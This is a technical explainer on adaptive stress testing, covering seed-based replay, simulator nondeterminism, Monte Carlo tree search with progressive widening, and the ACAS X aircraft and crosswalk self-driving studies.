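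The lists [17, 42] and [17, 17] both leave the walker at position 1 after two steps, because the safeguard cancels the second attempt to move by +1. If the next seed is 17, the first list leads to failure but the second doesn't, because the safeguard cancels the move again. A searcher that uses the lists treats these as two different states, whereas one that tracked only position and time would treat them as the same state, even though the same action leads to different outcomes.

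The drawback is that the searcher may also treat identical situations as different. A generator with 32-bit seeds accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, and about 3.4 billion of them would make the walker pause. Each of these seeds gives a different list, so what the searcher learns after one pause doesn't carry over to the others. This matters less with continuous disturbances, because two seeds almost never produce the same disturbance.

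Replaying also takes time. Trying 100 different final steps of a 50-step run takes 5,000 simulation steps, compared with 149 if the simulator could save its state after step 49 and reload it. The tree search that Lee and colleagues used starts every run from the beginning anyway, so replay added no extra work. Another way to deal with hidden state is to give the searcher a memory, as in the ship simulations of 2026.

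Seeds also make it easy to build a simulator from many separate parts, because each part can keep its own state and nobody has to write code to collect those states and pass them to the searcher. The same list of seeds can drive two simulators at once, which is how Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS.

### What a black box still has to provide

According to the abstract of the 2015 aircraft paper by Lee and colleagues, the method places "very few requirements" on the system. The system must provide basic controls, a way to check certain conditions, and a way to control the randomness. These requirements can be hard to meet when somebody else wrote the simulator.

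The searcher must control every source of randomness, including any inside the system under test. This was simple for ACAS X because the binary behaved deterministically. It is harder for two of the systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026). One is an industrial elevator dispatcher that uses a randomized optimization algorithm, so it can assign different elevators to the same passengers even though its simulator is deterministic. The other is a robot arm whose neural network turns random noise into movements. To test either with seeds, the tester would need access to the random generator inside the product.

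If a simulator had a separate random number generator for each pilot and both received seed 17, the pilots would draw the same random numbers and their manoeuvres would be linked. To avoid this, the simulator's parts can share one generator, or each can have its own seed. Lee and colleagues define a seed as a list of integers, which allows a separate seed for each part.

The simulator must also report the likelihood of each disturbance, so somebody has to know the disturbance model and write code to evaluate it. A simulator that draws gusts from an undocumented routine can be replayed, but the search can't distinguish likely gusts from unlikely ones.

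The failure test also needs access to the simulated world. In the aircraft study, the researchers could get both aircraft's positions from their own code, and only the collision avoidance program was closed to them. NASA's *fmdtools-AdaStress integration*, a worked example that tests a simulated water pump, needs similar access. A run fails if ten recorded water pressures exceed 15, and the miss distance is the number of recorded pressures at or below 15. Both calculations require the pressure history.

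### What the searcher loses by using seeds

Seeds have no meaningful order. If seed 17 makes a pilot descend gently, seed 18 may produce a hard climb. After a near miss, the search can't make the descent slightly steeper directly, so it has to try other seeds in case one of them does. This rules out methods that improve a disturbance by small adjustments, such as following a gradient, and a neural network can't learn anything from the numerical value of a seed.

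A seed also changes all the disturbances in a step together. In a two-aircraft encounter, it sets up to six commands, three for each pilot. Suppose a dangerous situation needs a suitable value for all six, and each command independently has a one in ten chance of getting one. Then only one seed in a million gives all six. If the searcher could set and judge each command separately, it would need about 60 tries. Giving each pilot a separate seed would help somewhat, because the searcher could keep one pilot's commands while redrawing the other's.

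Changing an early seed can also change the effects of later seeds. The disturbance model depends on the state, so the same random number may produce a different command once the aircraft are in different positions. The searcher can keep the beginning of a promising run unchanged, but replacing one disturbance in the middle may change the ones that follow.

Choosing seeds uniformly at random reproduces the disturbance model exactly, so an unguided run is an ordinary Monte Carlo run. The search needs no information about wind or pilots to produce realistic disturbances. But rare disturbances are as rare among seeds as in the model. If errors follow a bell curve, only about one seed in 16,000 gives an error more than four standard deviations from the mean. That is acceptable when the most likely failure consists of many ordinary disturbances, but a failure that requires one extreme disturbance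 will be hard to find.

### Exposing the random variables

AdaStress, NASA's software package for adaptive stress testing, has two interfaces for connecting a simulator. The *black-box* interface lets the searcher set a random seed, and the simulator does everything else internally. The *gray-box* interface exposes the simulator's random variables, and the searcher chooses their values and passes them back. The choice of interface limits which search algorithms the tester can use.

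Black-box and gray-box interfaces differ in the function that advances the simulation. According to the AdaStress manual, a black-box step must return the log probability of what happened, while a gray-box step takes the values of the random variables as an extra input. With the gray-box interface, a search can make a gust ten percent stronger without changing anything else.

"Gray" describes the environment here, and the system under test can stay completely closed. Lee and colleagues built their own simulator around the ACAS X binary, so they could in principle have exposed the pilots' commands while keeping the binary hidden. They would still have needed replay to restore the program's memory, but with a list of commands instead of a list of seeds. In a software package from SISL, a Stanford research group, the user defines a gray-box interface for the simulator and its environment and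 a black-box interface for the system, then chooses whether the search acts through seeds or sampled disturbances.

Hidden state makes replay necessary whichever interface the searcher uses, but seeds are needed only when the disturbances are also hidden or would take too much work to expose.

### Whether simulators repeat exactly

Replay works only if the same seeds always produce the same run. The ACAS X simulator suited this method because it used simple flight equations and updated once per second. Many driving simulators are less suited to it because they run on video game engines, which developers design for speed and smooth graphics.

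Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. They set up six scenes at a T-junction in which cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, and ran each scene 1,000 times. They used a fixed time step and varied how busy the computer was with other work. For each scene they found the largest spread in any car's or pedestrian's position at any moment, measured as a standard deviation:

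| Scene | All runs | Computer at most 75% busy, before any collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | under a billionth of a cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | under a billionth of a cm | under a billionth of a cm |

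The largest differences came after collisions. These differences matter little in adaptive stress testing when the failure is a collision, because the run stops there. The effect of a busy computer is a bigger problem, since testers often run many simulations on one machine to save time.

Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors, which people often blame for such differences, are the same every time the same program runs on the same hardware, as long as it performs the operations in the same order. The order can change when the computer divides the work among several processors or when other programs interrupt it. A game engine may also adjust its time step to the speed of the machine. Setting a seed does not affect the order of operations or the time step.

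Rare differences are easy to miss. In an early test by the same group, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who repeats a scene 100 times has a 74 percent chance of seeing no difference.

More recent results for CARLA are worse. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each with a neural network driving the car. In 96 of them (43.6 percent), the number of safety violations changed between runs. One of the least reliable measures was whether the car hit another vehicle. In a simpler simulator called MetaDrive, with a different driving program, results varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

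They also compared detailed recordings of repeated runs. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, which Osikowicz and colleagues attribute to the way CARLA sets up a scene. For a seed-action simulator, this would mean that Initialize doesn't restore the same starting state, so even a perfect replay of the seeds would begin from a different state. The tester may have trouble noticing this because, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place in the scene.

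The connection between the simulator and the system under test can also vary. The self-driving software Apollo consists of modules that send each other messages. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that its planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but that small differences in timing change which messages it receives. In one scene, the car crashed in 4 of 20 runs. Of 6,158 scenarios produced by eight testing methods, 187 gave different collision results when repeated.

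### When a replay goes wrong

If every step has a 1 percent chance of going differently, a replay of 49 steps has a 61 percent chance of reaching the intended state. The searcher cannot detect when a replay reaches a different state. It records the result under the same list of seeds, so its estimate for that list mixes outcomes from different states.

The search is also likely to pick out flukes, because it keeps the best run it has seen. Suppose it tries 1,000 lists of seeds that are normally safe, but each has a one in a thousand chance of ending in a collision because of an accident of timing. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one will end in a collision. The failure bonus puts that run ahead of every safe one, and the search may report it as the most likely failure. An engineer who replays those seeds will almost always see nothing go wrong.

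The reported likelihood would also be wrong, because it includes only the disturbances that the seeds control. If those disturbances lead to a collision once in a thousand runs, the collision is a thousand times less likely than reported. The earlier version of the reward by Lee and colleagues includes a second probability for randomness outside the searcher's control, but nobody knows the probability that a processor will finish two tasks in an unusual order.

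Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how much such variation can affect a search. They generated random driving tests in five set-ups, using the CARLA and BeamNG simulators. Depending on the set-up and the safety requirement, between 1 and 74 percent of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. A search that ran each test several times and kept the worst result found between 12 and 888 more failures than one that ran each test once. Some of the differing runs looked like normal driving, but in one, a car that usually drove without trouble left the road, crossed a parking lot and hit a building for no apparent reason.

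The simplest precaution is to check for repeatability before searching. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. That would reveal a problem as common as the one they found in CARLA. But it can't rule out rare differences in any one scenario. If a scenario diverges in three runs out of a thousand, ten runs have about a 97 percent chance of missing it.

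After the search, the tester can replay each reported failure many times and record how often it recurs. Valle and colleagues use repeated runs and statistical comparisons in this way while cutting a failing test down to the events that matter. Their shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out parts of the simulation where unrelated variation could build up.

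Another option is to save more than the seeds. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged during a run, then fed the same inputs to the planning module alone. This let them reproduce the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions every time. Because the planner's decisions don't move the car during a replay, this method can show whether a repaired planner decides differently at a given moment, but not whether the car would then avoid the crash.

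## Searching the aircraft encounters: Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening

For each aircraft encounter, the searcher must choose a sequence of up to 50 seeds, one for each second of flight. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known for its use in programs that play Go. In each simulated run, the algorithm bases the first choices on the results of earlier runs and makes the rest at random.

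### One run of the search

The search builds a tree. Each node is a list of seeds, starting with the empty list at the root, and each branch adds one seed to the list. For every seed it has tried at a node, the search records the number of tries and the average return of the runs that followed. A run has four stages:

- Selection: starting at the root, the search picks a seed at each node and moves down, until it reaches a list of seeds that isn't in the tree yet.
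- Expansion: it adds that list to the tree as a new node.
- Rollout: it finishes the run with random seeds.
- Backup: it updates the counts and averages at the nodes it passed through.

Selection has to balance seeds that have done well against seeds that the search has hardly tried. At node s, the search picks the seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c × √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Here Q(s, x) is the average return after choosing seed x at node s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has chosen x there. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the search tries a seed more often and grows slowly while it tries others. The constant c scales the bonus, and Lee and colleagues used 100. This rule is called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

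Suppose the search is on its eighth visit to a node with three seeds. The returns are invented, but their size is realistic for the aircraft tests:

| Seed | Times tried | Average return | Bonus | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | −1,500 | 72 | −1,428 |
| B | 2 | −1,520 | 102 | −1,418 |
| C | 1 | −1,700 | 144 | −1,556 |

The search picks B, although A has the better average. If the run then returns −1,400, B's average rises to −1,480.

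### Too many seeds to try twice

A seed the search has never tried has an infinite bonus because the formula divides by zero. The plain algorithm therefore tries every action once before it repeats any, as *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025) points out. That works for a board game with a few hundred legal moves. But with 4.3 billion seeds and 2,000 runs, every run would start with a new seed and continue at random. The search would never use what it had recorded, so it would amount to ordinary Monte Carlo simulation.

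Progressive widening fixes this by limiting how many seeds a node may have. When the search visits a node, it draws a new random seed only if the number of seeds already there is less than

k × N^w

where N is the number of visits to the node, including the current one. Otherwise it has to choose among the existing seeds. (The papers call the exponent alpha.) Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and w to 0.85. A node then gains its first seed at visit 1, its second at visit 3, its third at visit 6 and its fourth at visit 9. In the example above, the limit at visit 8 is 2.93, so the search has to reuse A, B or C. At visit 9 the limit is 3.24, so it draws a fourth seed.

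*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) still uses the rule to plan how to move several objects, but takes each new action from a learned policy instead of drawing it uniformly at random.

### How much of a path the tree controls

Lee and colleagues gave each two-aircraft encounter 2,000 runs of at most 50 steps. The first run creates the root, and the other 1,999 count as visits to it, so the root ends with 320 seeds. The search tries each seed about six times on average.

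If the search spread its visits evenly, the tree would be about four seeds deep, because a node with five visits has just two seeds of its own. The other 46 steps of a full-length run would be random. The tree is deepest if the search returns to the same seed at each level whenever the widening rule allows. Even then, new seeds take up 320 visits at the root, 276 at the next node, 237 at the one after that, and so on, until the visits run out at a depth of about 24 seeds. So at least half of every 50-step path comes from a random rollout.

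The true depth lies between 4 and 24 and depends on how c compares with the differences between returns. In the comparison with Monte Carlo by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, the best returns, averaged over 100 encounters, lie roughly between −2,200 and −1,400. The log-likelihood of a path is only in the tens, which suggests that the reward counted the miss distance in feet. On that scale, a c of 100 is modest. After 2,000 visits to the root, a seed tried once has a bonus worth 276 feet. Random flying can easily change the miss distance by more than that, so the search probably concentrates on a few seeds and the depth is probably closer to 24.

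With a modest exploration constant, one unlucky rollout is enough in practice to rule out a seed for good, unless the favourite's average falls. Suppose the only run after some seed scored 500 points below the current favourite. For the search to try that seed again, its bonus has to exceed 500, which requires log N to exceed 25, or about 72 billion visits.

The exponent w matters more than k. With k = 1 and w = 0.5, the root would have had 45 seeds instead of 320, and the deepest branch could have reached the end of the run. Lee and colleagues don't explain why they chose w = 0.85, which produces a broad, shallow tree.

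Such a tree can still help a lot, because it doesn't need to specify the whole path. Suppose one random run in a million ends in a near mid-air collision, but one in a thousand does if the first ten seconds go a certain way. Once the search has found those ten seconds, a few hundred rollouts from there have a fair chance of finding a near mid-air collision.

### The published algorithm, step by step

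Lee and colleagues call their version MCTS-SA, short for Monte Carlo tree search for seed-action simulators. The main loop starts with an empty tree and a best return of minus infinity. For each run, it resets the simulator and calls Simulate with an empty list of seeds. If the return is higher than the best so far, the loop saves it with the full list of seeds that produced it.

Simulate takes the current list of seeds and does the following:

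1. If the list isn't in the tree, add it with a visit count of zero, finish the run with a rollout and return the total reward.
2. Otherwise, add one to the node's visit count.
3. If the widening rule allows it, draw a new seed at random and add it to the node.
4. Choose the seed with the highest sum of average return and exploration bonus.
5. Check whether the run has ended, then call the simulator's Step function with the seed and compute the reward.
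6. If the run had ended, save the list of seeds and return the reward.
7. Otherwise, append the seed to the list and call Simulate again with the longer list.
8. Add the reward from step 5 to the result of that call. Use the total to update the average for the chosen seed, then return it.

The rollout function is a shorter version of the same procedure. It repeatedly draws a random seed and calls Step until the run ends, without recording anything about the individual seeds.

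Step 4 always selects a seed drawn in step 3, because its bonus is infinite. On a node's first visit, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because the log of 1 is zero. A program has to handle this case, which it can do by selecting the node's only seed. Each run adds at most one node, so the tree never has more than 2,000.

The computing time is roughly the number of runs times the time each run takes. A run consists of one reset and up to 51 calls to Step. That makes about 100,000 calls per encounter, or 10 million for 100 encounters. The bookkeeping for the tree adds a little time.

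### Why only the seeds need widening

Many papers on this kind of search, including *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (2025), use *double* progressive widening. The second widening limits how many different next states the search keeps for each action, which matters when the same action in the same state can lead to different results.

*Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* (Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues, 2011) introduced double progressive widening with a small problem that single widening fails to solve. A player starts at position 0 and makes two moves, each between 0 and 1, with a little random noise added. After each move, the player earns 70 points if the position is below 1, nothing if it is between 1 and 1.7, and 100 points if it is beyond 1.7. The best plan is to stop just short of 1 and then move past 1.7, for a total of 170 points.

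With single widening, the search converged to 140, and more computing time made its results worse. Because of the noise, the same first move never leads to the same position twice, so the search visits each second position only once and cannot find a good second move from there. It therefore values each first move as if the second move were random. A random second move earns 24 points on average from 0.8, because it usually lands in the gap, but always earns 70 from 0. So the search stays near 0 and earns 70 twice. With double widening, the search returns to positions it has already seen, and it reached 170.

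In a reproducible seed-action simulator, the same list of seeds always leads to the same state, so the search can return to known states without a second widening rule.

The trap problem still applies to the aircraft search. Seeds beyond the last node in the tree are random, so the search evaluates the early seconds of flight much as single widening evaluated the first move. It favours openings after which random seeds tend to bring the aircraft close together, and it may neglect an opening that leads to a near mid-air collision only if a particular manoeuvre follows.

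### Averages in a search for one best path

Monte Carlo tree search was designed to choose the next move in an uncertain situation. It usually returns the action it tried most often at the root. Couëtoux and colleagues remark that this surprises newcomers but works much better than picking the action with the best average. The best average may come from a single lucky run.

Adaptive stress testing needs a complete path instead of a first move, so a failure found by luck is still useful. If one run out of 2,000 ends in a near mid-air collision, anyone can replay it from its seeds. The main loop therefore saves the best path separately. The tree alone would lose it, because it doesn't record the seeds used in a rollout, and the rollout makes up at least half of a full-length path.

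The search still uses average returns to choose where to look next, which can lead it away from failures. Suppose that after seed A, the aircraft miss each other by about 1,500 feet in every run. After seed B, they miss by 2,000 feet in 95 runs out of 100, and the other five runs end in a near mid-air collision with a return of −40. The average return is about −1,500 for A and −1,902 for B, so the search will mostly pick A, although all the failures follow B.

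This affects the search for the *most likely* failure more than the search for any failure. Once a run after B produces a near mid-air collision, the main loop saves that run. To find a likelier collision, the search would have to keep exploring around B. But two failures may differ by only ten points of log-likelihood, while the returns being averaged differ by hundreds of feet and the exploration bonus is often around 100. Differences in likelihood therefore have little influence on where the search goes. The failures it finds tend to be fairly likely mainly because random seeds produce likely disturbances more often than unlikely ones, and because the main loop keeps the best path.

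Ranking seeds by their best return instead of their average would fix the example, but a mediocre seed tried 100 times will often have a better best run than a good seed tried three times. One compromise, described in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019), is a variant for single-player games that adds a term for how widely the results at a node vary. Another, in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025), combines the values of a node's actions with a power mean, which raises each value to the power p, averages the results weighted by visits, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. If nine visits went to an action worth 0.1 and one to an action worth 1, the result is 0.19 for p = 1, 0.33 for p = 2 and 0.56 for p = 4. The values must not be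 negative, so a tester would first have to shift the returns used in adaptive stress testing.

### Does the search converge?

Lee and colleagues cite Couëtoux and colleagues for the claim that tree search with progressive widening converges to the optimal solution as the number of runs increases, but the cited paper doesn't prove this. Couëtoux and colleagues use the same logarithmic bonus as Lee and colleagues, give an informal argument and report experiments. They conclude that a formal proof of consistency for double widening "has not been given".

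Two years later, Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013) published a proof for a different exploration bonus in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*. They replaced the logarithm of the visit count with a power of it, so the bonus becomes √(N(s)^e / N(s, x)) for some small e. They write that they don't know whether similar results hold without this change.

Auger and colleagues' theorem suits seeds in that it needs only a procedure that draws actions at random, with some chance of drawing a nearly optimal one. But it also prescribes the widening exponents. For a tree 50 levels deep, the exponent at the root has to be 1/497, whereas Lee and colleagues used 0.85. With an exponent of 1/497, the root would get its second seed after 2⁴⁹⁷ visits, or about 4 × 10¹⁴⁹. The theorem's error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/500) after n runs, so halving it takes about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰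 times as many runs. Auger and colleagues also departed from the prescribed values in their own experiments, where they tuned the constants by hand.

The logarithmic bonus is a problem even with a small, fixed set of actions. Shah and colleagues found that the original 2006 convergence proof for UCT is incomplete. Because the search keeps changing its choices further down the tree, the average return at a node converges more slowly than an average of independent draws, but the proof assumes it converges as quickly. They proved convergence for a bonus proportional to N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, x)^(1/2), and they note that the Go program AlphaGo Zero also used a polynomial bonus. With the same constant of 100, a seed left 500 points behind the favourite by one unlucky run would get a second try after about 625 visits under the polynomial bonus, instead of 72 billion under the logarithmic one.

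| Work | Exploration bonus | Actions | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | Logarithmic | Seeds, with widening | Cited, not proved |
| Couëtoux and colleagues | Logarithmic | Infinite, with double widening | Informal argument |
| Auger and colleagues | Polynomial | Infinite, with double widening | Proved, with very small exponents |
| Shah and colleagues | Polynomial | Finite | Proved |
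| Dam | Polynomial | Continuous, split into regions | Proved |

Later proofs haven't closed the gap. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a polynomial bonus and a finite set of actions. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) considers widening applied to observations, but it analyses the process at a single moment and treats the number of branches as fixed. Dam's method and its predecessor *POLY-HOOT* split the range of actions into smaller and smaller regions and assume that nearby actions have similar results. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated results, so their guarantees don't apply to a simulator whose actions are seeds.

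All these theorems concern the average returns in the tree. A much simpler argument covers the saved best path and works with any bonus. Whenever the root gains a seed, the search uses it at once and finishes the run with a rollout, so every seed in that run is random and the run is ordinary Monte Carlo. The root keeps gaining seeds as the search continues, so the saved path will eventually come as close as we like to the best possible return. But this guarantees no more than random simulation does, and the search needs about 26 million runs in total to include a million of these random ones. If the method finds failures quickly, that is an experimental result that no convergence theorem explains.

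### Near-collisions between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. This rate doesn't measure the risk to flights that come close to each other, because they drew the starting positions from a distribution of encounters likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and the search then looked for the worst plausible outcome. In nearly six million simulated encounters at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the risk with a later version of ACAS X was about 1.7 in 10,000.

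One of the 18 shows how the timing of an advisory can make an encounter worse. Two aircraft are turning towards each other when the system in the first aircraft issues an advisory. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, and in that time the aircraft cross in altitude. The first aircraft is now below the other and climbs towards it. The system later reverses the advisory, but the pilot needs another three seconds to react, and the near mid-air collision happens 36 seconds into the encounter. This path has the density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ mentioned earlier. Since the tree reaches at most about 24 seeds, random rollouts supplied at least the last third of the path.

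Lee and colleagues point out that several things had to go wrong together. Besides the crossing, the turns shortened the time available, and the first aircraft had changed its vertical speed twice before the advisory. They sorted the other failures by hand and found a few recurring patterns:

- One aircraft turns at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descends fast.
- A pilot manoeuvres against the advisory during the five-second delay and only then obeys it.
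- Two aircraft are flying level at different altitudes, and one suddenly climbs or dives towards the other just as they are about to pass.

An example of the first pattern has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 12 times that of the crossing encounter, but Lee and colleagues call the combination operationally very unlikely. The two densities aren't directly comparable, because one path lasts 48 seconds and the other 36.

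The sudden manoeuvres are partly due to the simulator, which omits a warning that real pilots receive. The real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, which makes such mistakes rarer, so the disturbance model overstates how often they happen. A designer could still make the system intervene earlier, but it would then also alert the pilots of many flights that were never in danger. Lee and colleagues consider these encounters so rare that the designer has to weigh preventing them against the extra alerts.

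### Three aircraft and conflicting messages

The searches with three aircraft used 1,000 runs each and found a near mid-air collision in 25 of 100 encounters, compared with 18 of 100 for two aircraft. This doesn't establish that three aircraft are more dangerous than two, because a difference of this size could be due to chance and the starting positions for three aircraft came from a different model than those for two.

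The most useful failure came from the coordination messages that aircraft exchange in pairs. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting instructions from the other two. It then stays level while the others fly around it. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. All three systems then gave their pilots the same vertical speed to follow, so the aircraft kept closing in without gaining any vertical separation. In one example, the near mid-air collision came after 38 seconds, and the encounter had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷.

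When Lee and colleagues reported this to the ACAS X developers, they learned that it was a known issue with pairwise coordination, and that the teams for ACAS X and the older TCAS were both working on it. The search had found a real design problem in a compiled program without any information about how the coordination worked, which is good evidence that not all the failures it finds are quirks of the simulator.

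Other three-aircraft failures are harder to act on. In one, an aircraft has to avoid a neighbour below it and another descending from above. Lee and colleagues say it's unclear whether any satisfactory way to do this exists.

### Failures that only one system has

To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues drove both systems with the same seeds and rewarded the same tree search when the first system failed and the second didn't. They call this differential adaptive stress testing. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 runs each, kept the ten best paths from each, and then swapped the roles of the two systems.

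| System that fails | System that stays safe | Failing paths | Starting positions they came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize the 39 percent increase in failing paths. The number of starting positions that led to failures is the better measure, since paths from the same start are often variations on one failure. TCAS failed from more than twice as many starting positions as ACAS X. Both counts are small compared with 2,700, and both agree with earlier Monte Carlo studies that found ACAS X safer.

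ACAS X issues advisories later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude, and the advisories and delayed responses make them cross in altitude three times.

The reward for this comparison is less suited to finding the most likely failure. It adds the miss distance of the system that stays safe, so it increases as that system's aircraft get further apart. If distances are in feet, another 100 feet of separation raises the return as much as making the path e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The path with the highest return may therefore be one where the safe system keeps the aircraft far apart, even if other failures are much more likely.

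### The comparison with Monte Carlo

Lee and colleagues also gave the tree search and Monte Carlo simulation equal computing time on the same laptop, from about 500 to 2,500 seconds. They compared time instead of runs because the tree search has extra bookkeeping. Over 100 two-aircraft encounters, the tree search found more near mid-air collisions when given more time, while Monte Carlo found none in any of the times tested. Lee and colleagues had already reported in 2015, in the first study of the method, that tree search did significantly better than Monte Carlo at finding failures and at finding likely ones.

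It is a little surprising that no Monte Carlo runs failed. Two thousand random runs for each of 100 encounters would make 200,000 runs, and about 35 of them should fail at the rate of 1.7 in 10,000 from Lincoln Laboratory's simulations. The difference may be due to the noiseless sensors and perfectly obedient pilots in the simulator Lee and colleagues used, or to the choice of encounters, since 100 starting positions are a small sample. Either way, how often random runs fail depends heavily on the details of the simulator.

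Random simulation is also the weakest possible baseline. The comparison shows that using earlier results helps the search, but not that a tree is the best way to use them. It also can't show whether any of the paths found was the most likely failure, because nobody knows the most likely failure in these encounters.

### Searches that find nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search returned a path without a near mid-air collision, but one may still have been reachable. In the timing experiment, the search kept finding more failures as the computing budget grew, some of them in encounters that had looked safe after a short search, which suggests that it missed at least some in the 82.

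An unsuccessful search still supports a modest statistical claim. Of the 2,000 runs, the first run and the 320 that introduced a new seed at the root used only random seeds. These 321 runs are therefore a fair sample from the disturbance model, even though the rest are not. If none of them failed, we can say with 95 percent confidence that a random run from that starting position fails less than about 0.9 percent of the time. That is a weak bound for a safety system. Lowering it to one in a million this way would take about 94 million search runs for a single encounter, compared with three million runs of plain Monte Carlo simulation.

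## A car at a pedestrian crosswalk: chosen disturbances and deep reinforcement learning

In the aircraft study, the searcher could swap one seed for another, but it couldn't make a pilot's turn slightly sharper. Koren and colleagues removed that limit in their study of a self-driving car at a pedestrian crosswalk. Their simulator takes the disturbances as input, so a searcher can set a pedestrian's acceleration or a sensor error to any value. They used the simulator to compare the seed-based tree search with a neural network that learns which disturbances to choose.

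### The scene

A car drives at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) towards a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road. Its control program is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues changed it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, which makes the car stop at the crosswalk. The program ignores anyone who hasn't stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues say this isn't a safe design, but they wanted to test the search rather than build a good control program.

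At each step, the searcher sets six numbers for each pedestrian:

- two accelerations, one along the road and one across it;
- two errors in the car's reading of the pedestrian's velocity;
- two errors in its reading of the pedestrian's position.

A run lasts up to 100 steps, so a full-length path has 600 numbers to choose with one pedestrian and 1,200 with two.

The disturbance model is a bell curve centred on zero for each number, so the most likely pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction whatever the car does. The spread is 0.01 for lateral acceleration and 0.1 for everything else. Koren and colleagues call these values entries of the covariance matrix, which would make them variances, but they write them with the symbol for standard deviations. A lateral acceleration of 0.2 is two standard deviations from the mean if 0.01 is a variance, and 20 if it is a standard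 deviation.

In all three of the study's scenarios, pedestrians walk at 1.4 metres per second. In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane. In scenario 2, one pedestrian starts 4 metres away. Scenario 3 has two pedestrians: one starts 2 metres away on the near side and the other starts 5 metres away on the far side.

These distances largely decide how hard each search is. In their later paper on the formulation, Koren and colleagues place the car 35 metres from the crosswalk. If the original study did the same, a car that doesn't brake arrives after 3.1 seconds. In scenario 2, an undisturbed pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane after 2.9 seconds and is still in front of the car when it arrives. In scenario 1, the pedestrian would by then be 2.4 metres past the middle, so the searcher has to slow the pedestrian down or turn them towards the car.

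### A network that outputs disturbances

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy. For each pedestrian, the network in the crosswalk study receives four numbers: the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car in both directions. It returns the centres of six bell curves, from which the searcher draws the disturbances. Training also adjusts the widths of the curves, but they are the same in every state.

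The network's curves determine which disturbances the searcher tries, while a separate disturbance model is used to calculate how likely those disturbances would be in reality. The network can centre a curve on a sensor error of five standard deviations and try such errors in every run, whereas fewer than one random seed in a million would produce one that large. The reward then penalizes the searcher for such an unlikely choice.

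Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the simulator with the current policy until it has produced a batch of 4,000 steps.
2. For each disturbance in the batch, estimate its *advantage*, which is how much better the return was than the policy usually gets from that state.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that disturbances with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

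This is a *policy gradient* method. Take a single disturbance whose curve has centre m and standard deviation σ. If the searcher drew the value x and its advantage was A, that draw pushes the centre by an amount proportional to

A × (x − m) / σ²

Suppose m is 0 and σ is 1. The searcher draws 0.8 in one run, with an advantage of 50, and −0.5 in another, with an advantage of −30. The pushes on m are 0.8 × 50 = 40 and −0.5 × −30 = 15, both upwards. The bad result at −0.5 is a reason to try larger numbers, whereas the searcher can't learn anything about seed 18 from a bad result with seed 17.

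One noisy batch can push the weights too far and ruin a working policy. Koren and colleagues therefore used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the network's output distributions may change in one update. They still needed batches of at least 4,000 steps, because the results varied too much with smaller ones.

A network also applies what it learns in one state to similar states. If it learns to turn a pedestrian left three metres from the car, it will output much the same move at 3.1 metres. The tree keeps a separate record for every list of seeds, so the search would have to learn the move at 3.1 metres separately.

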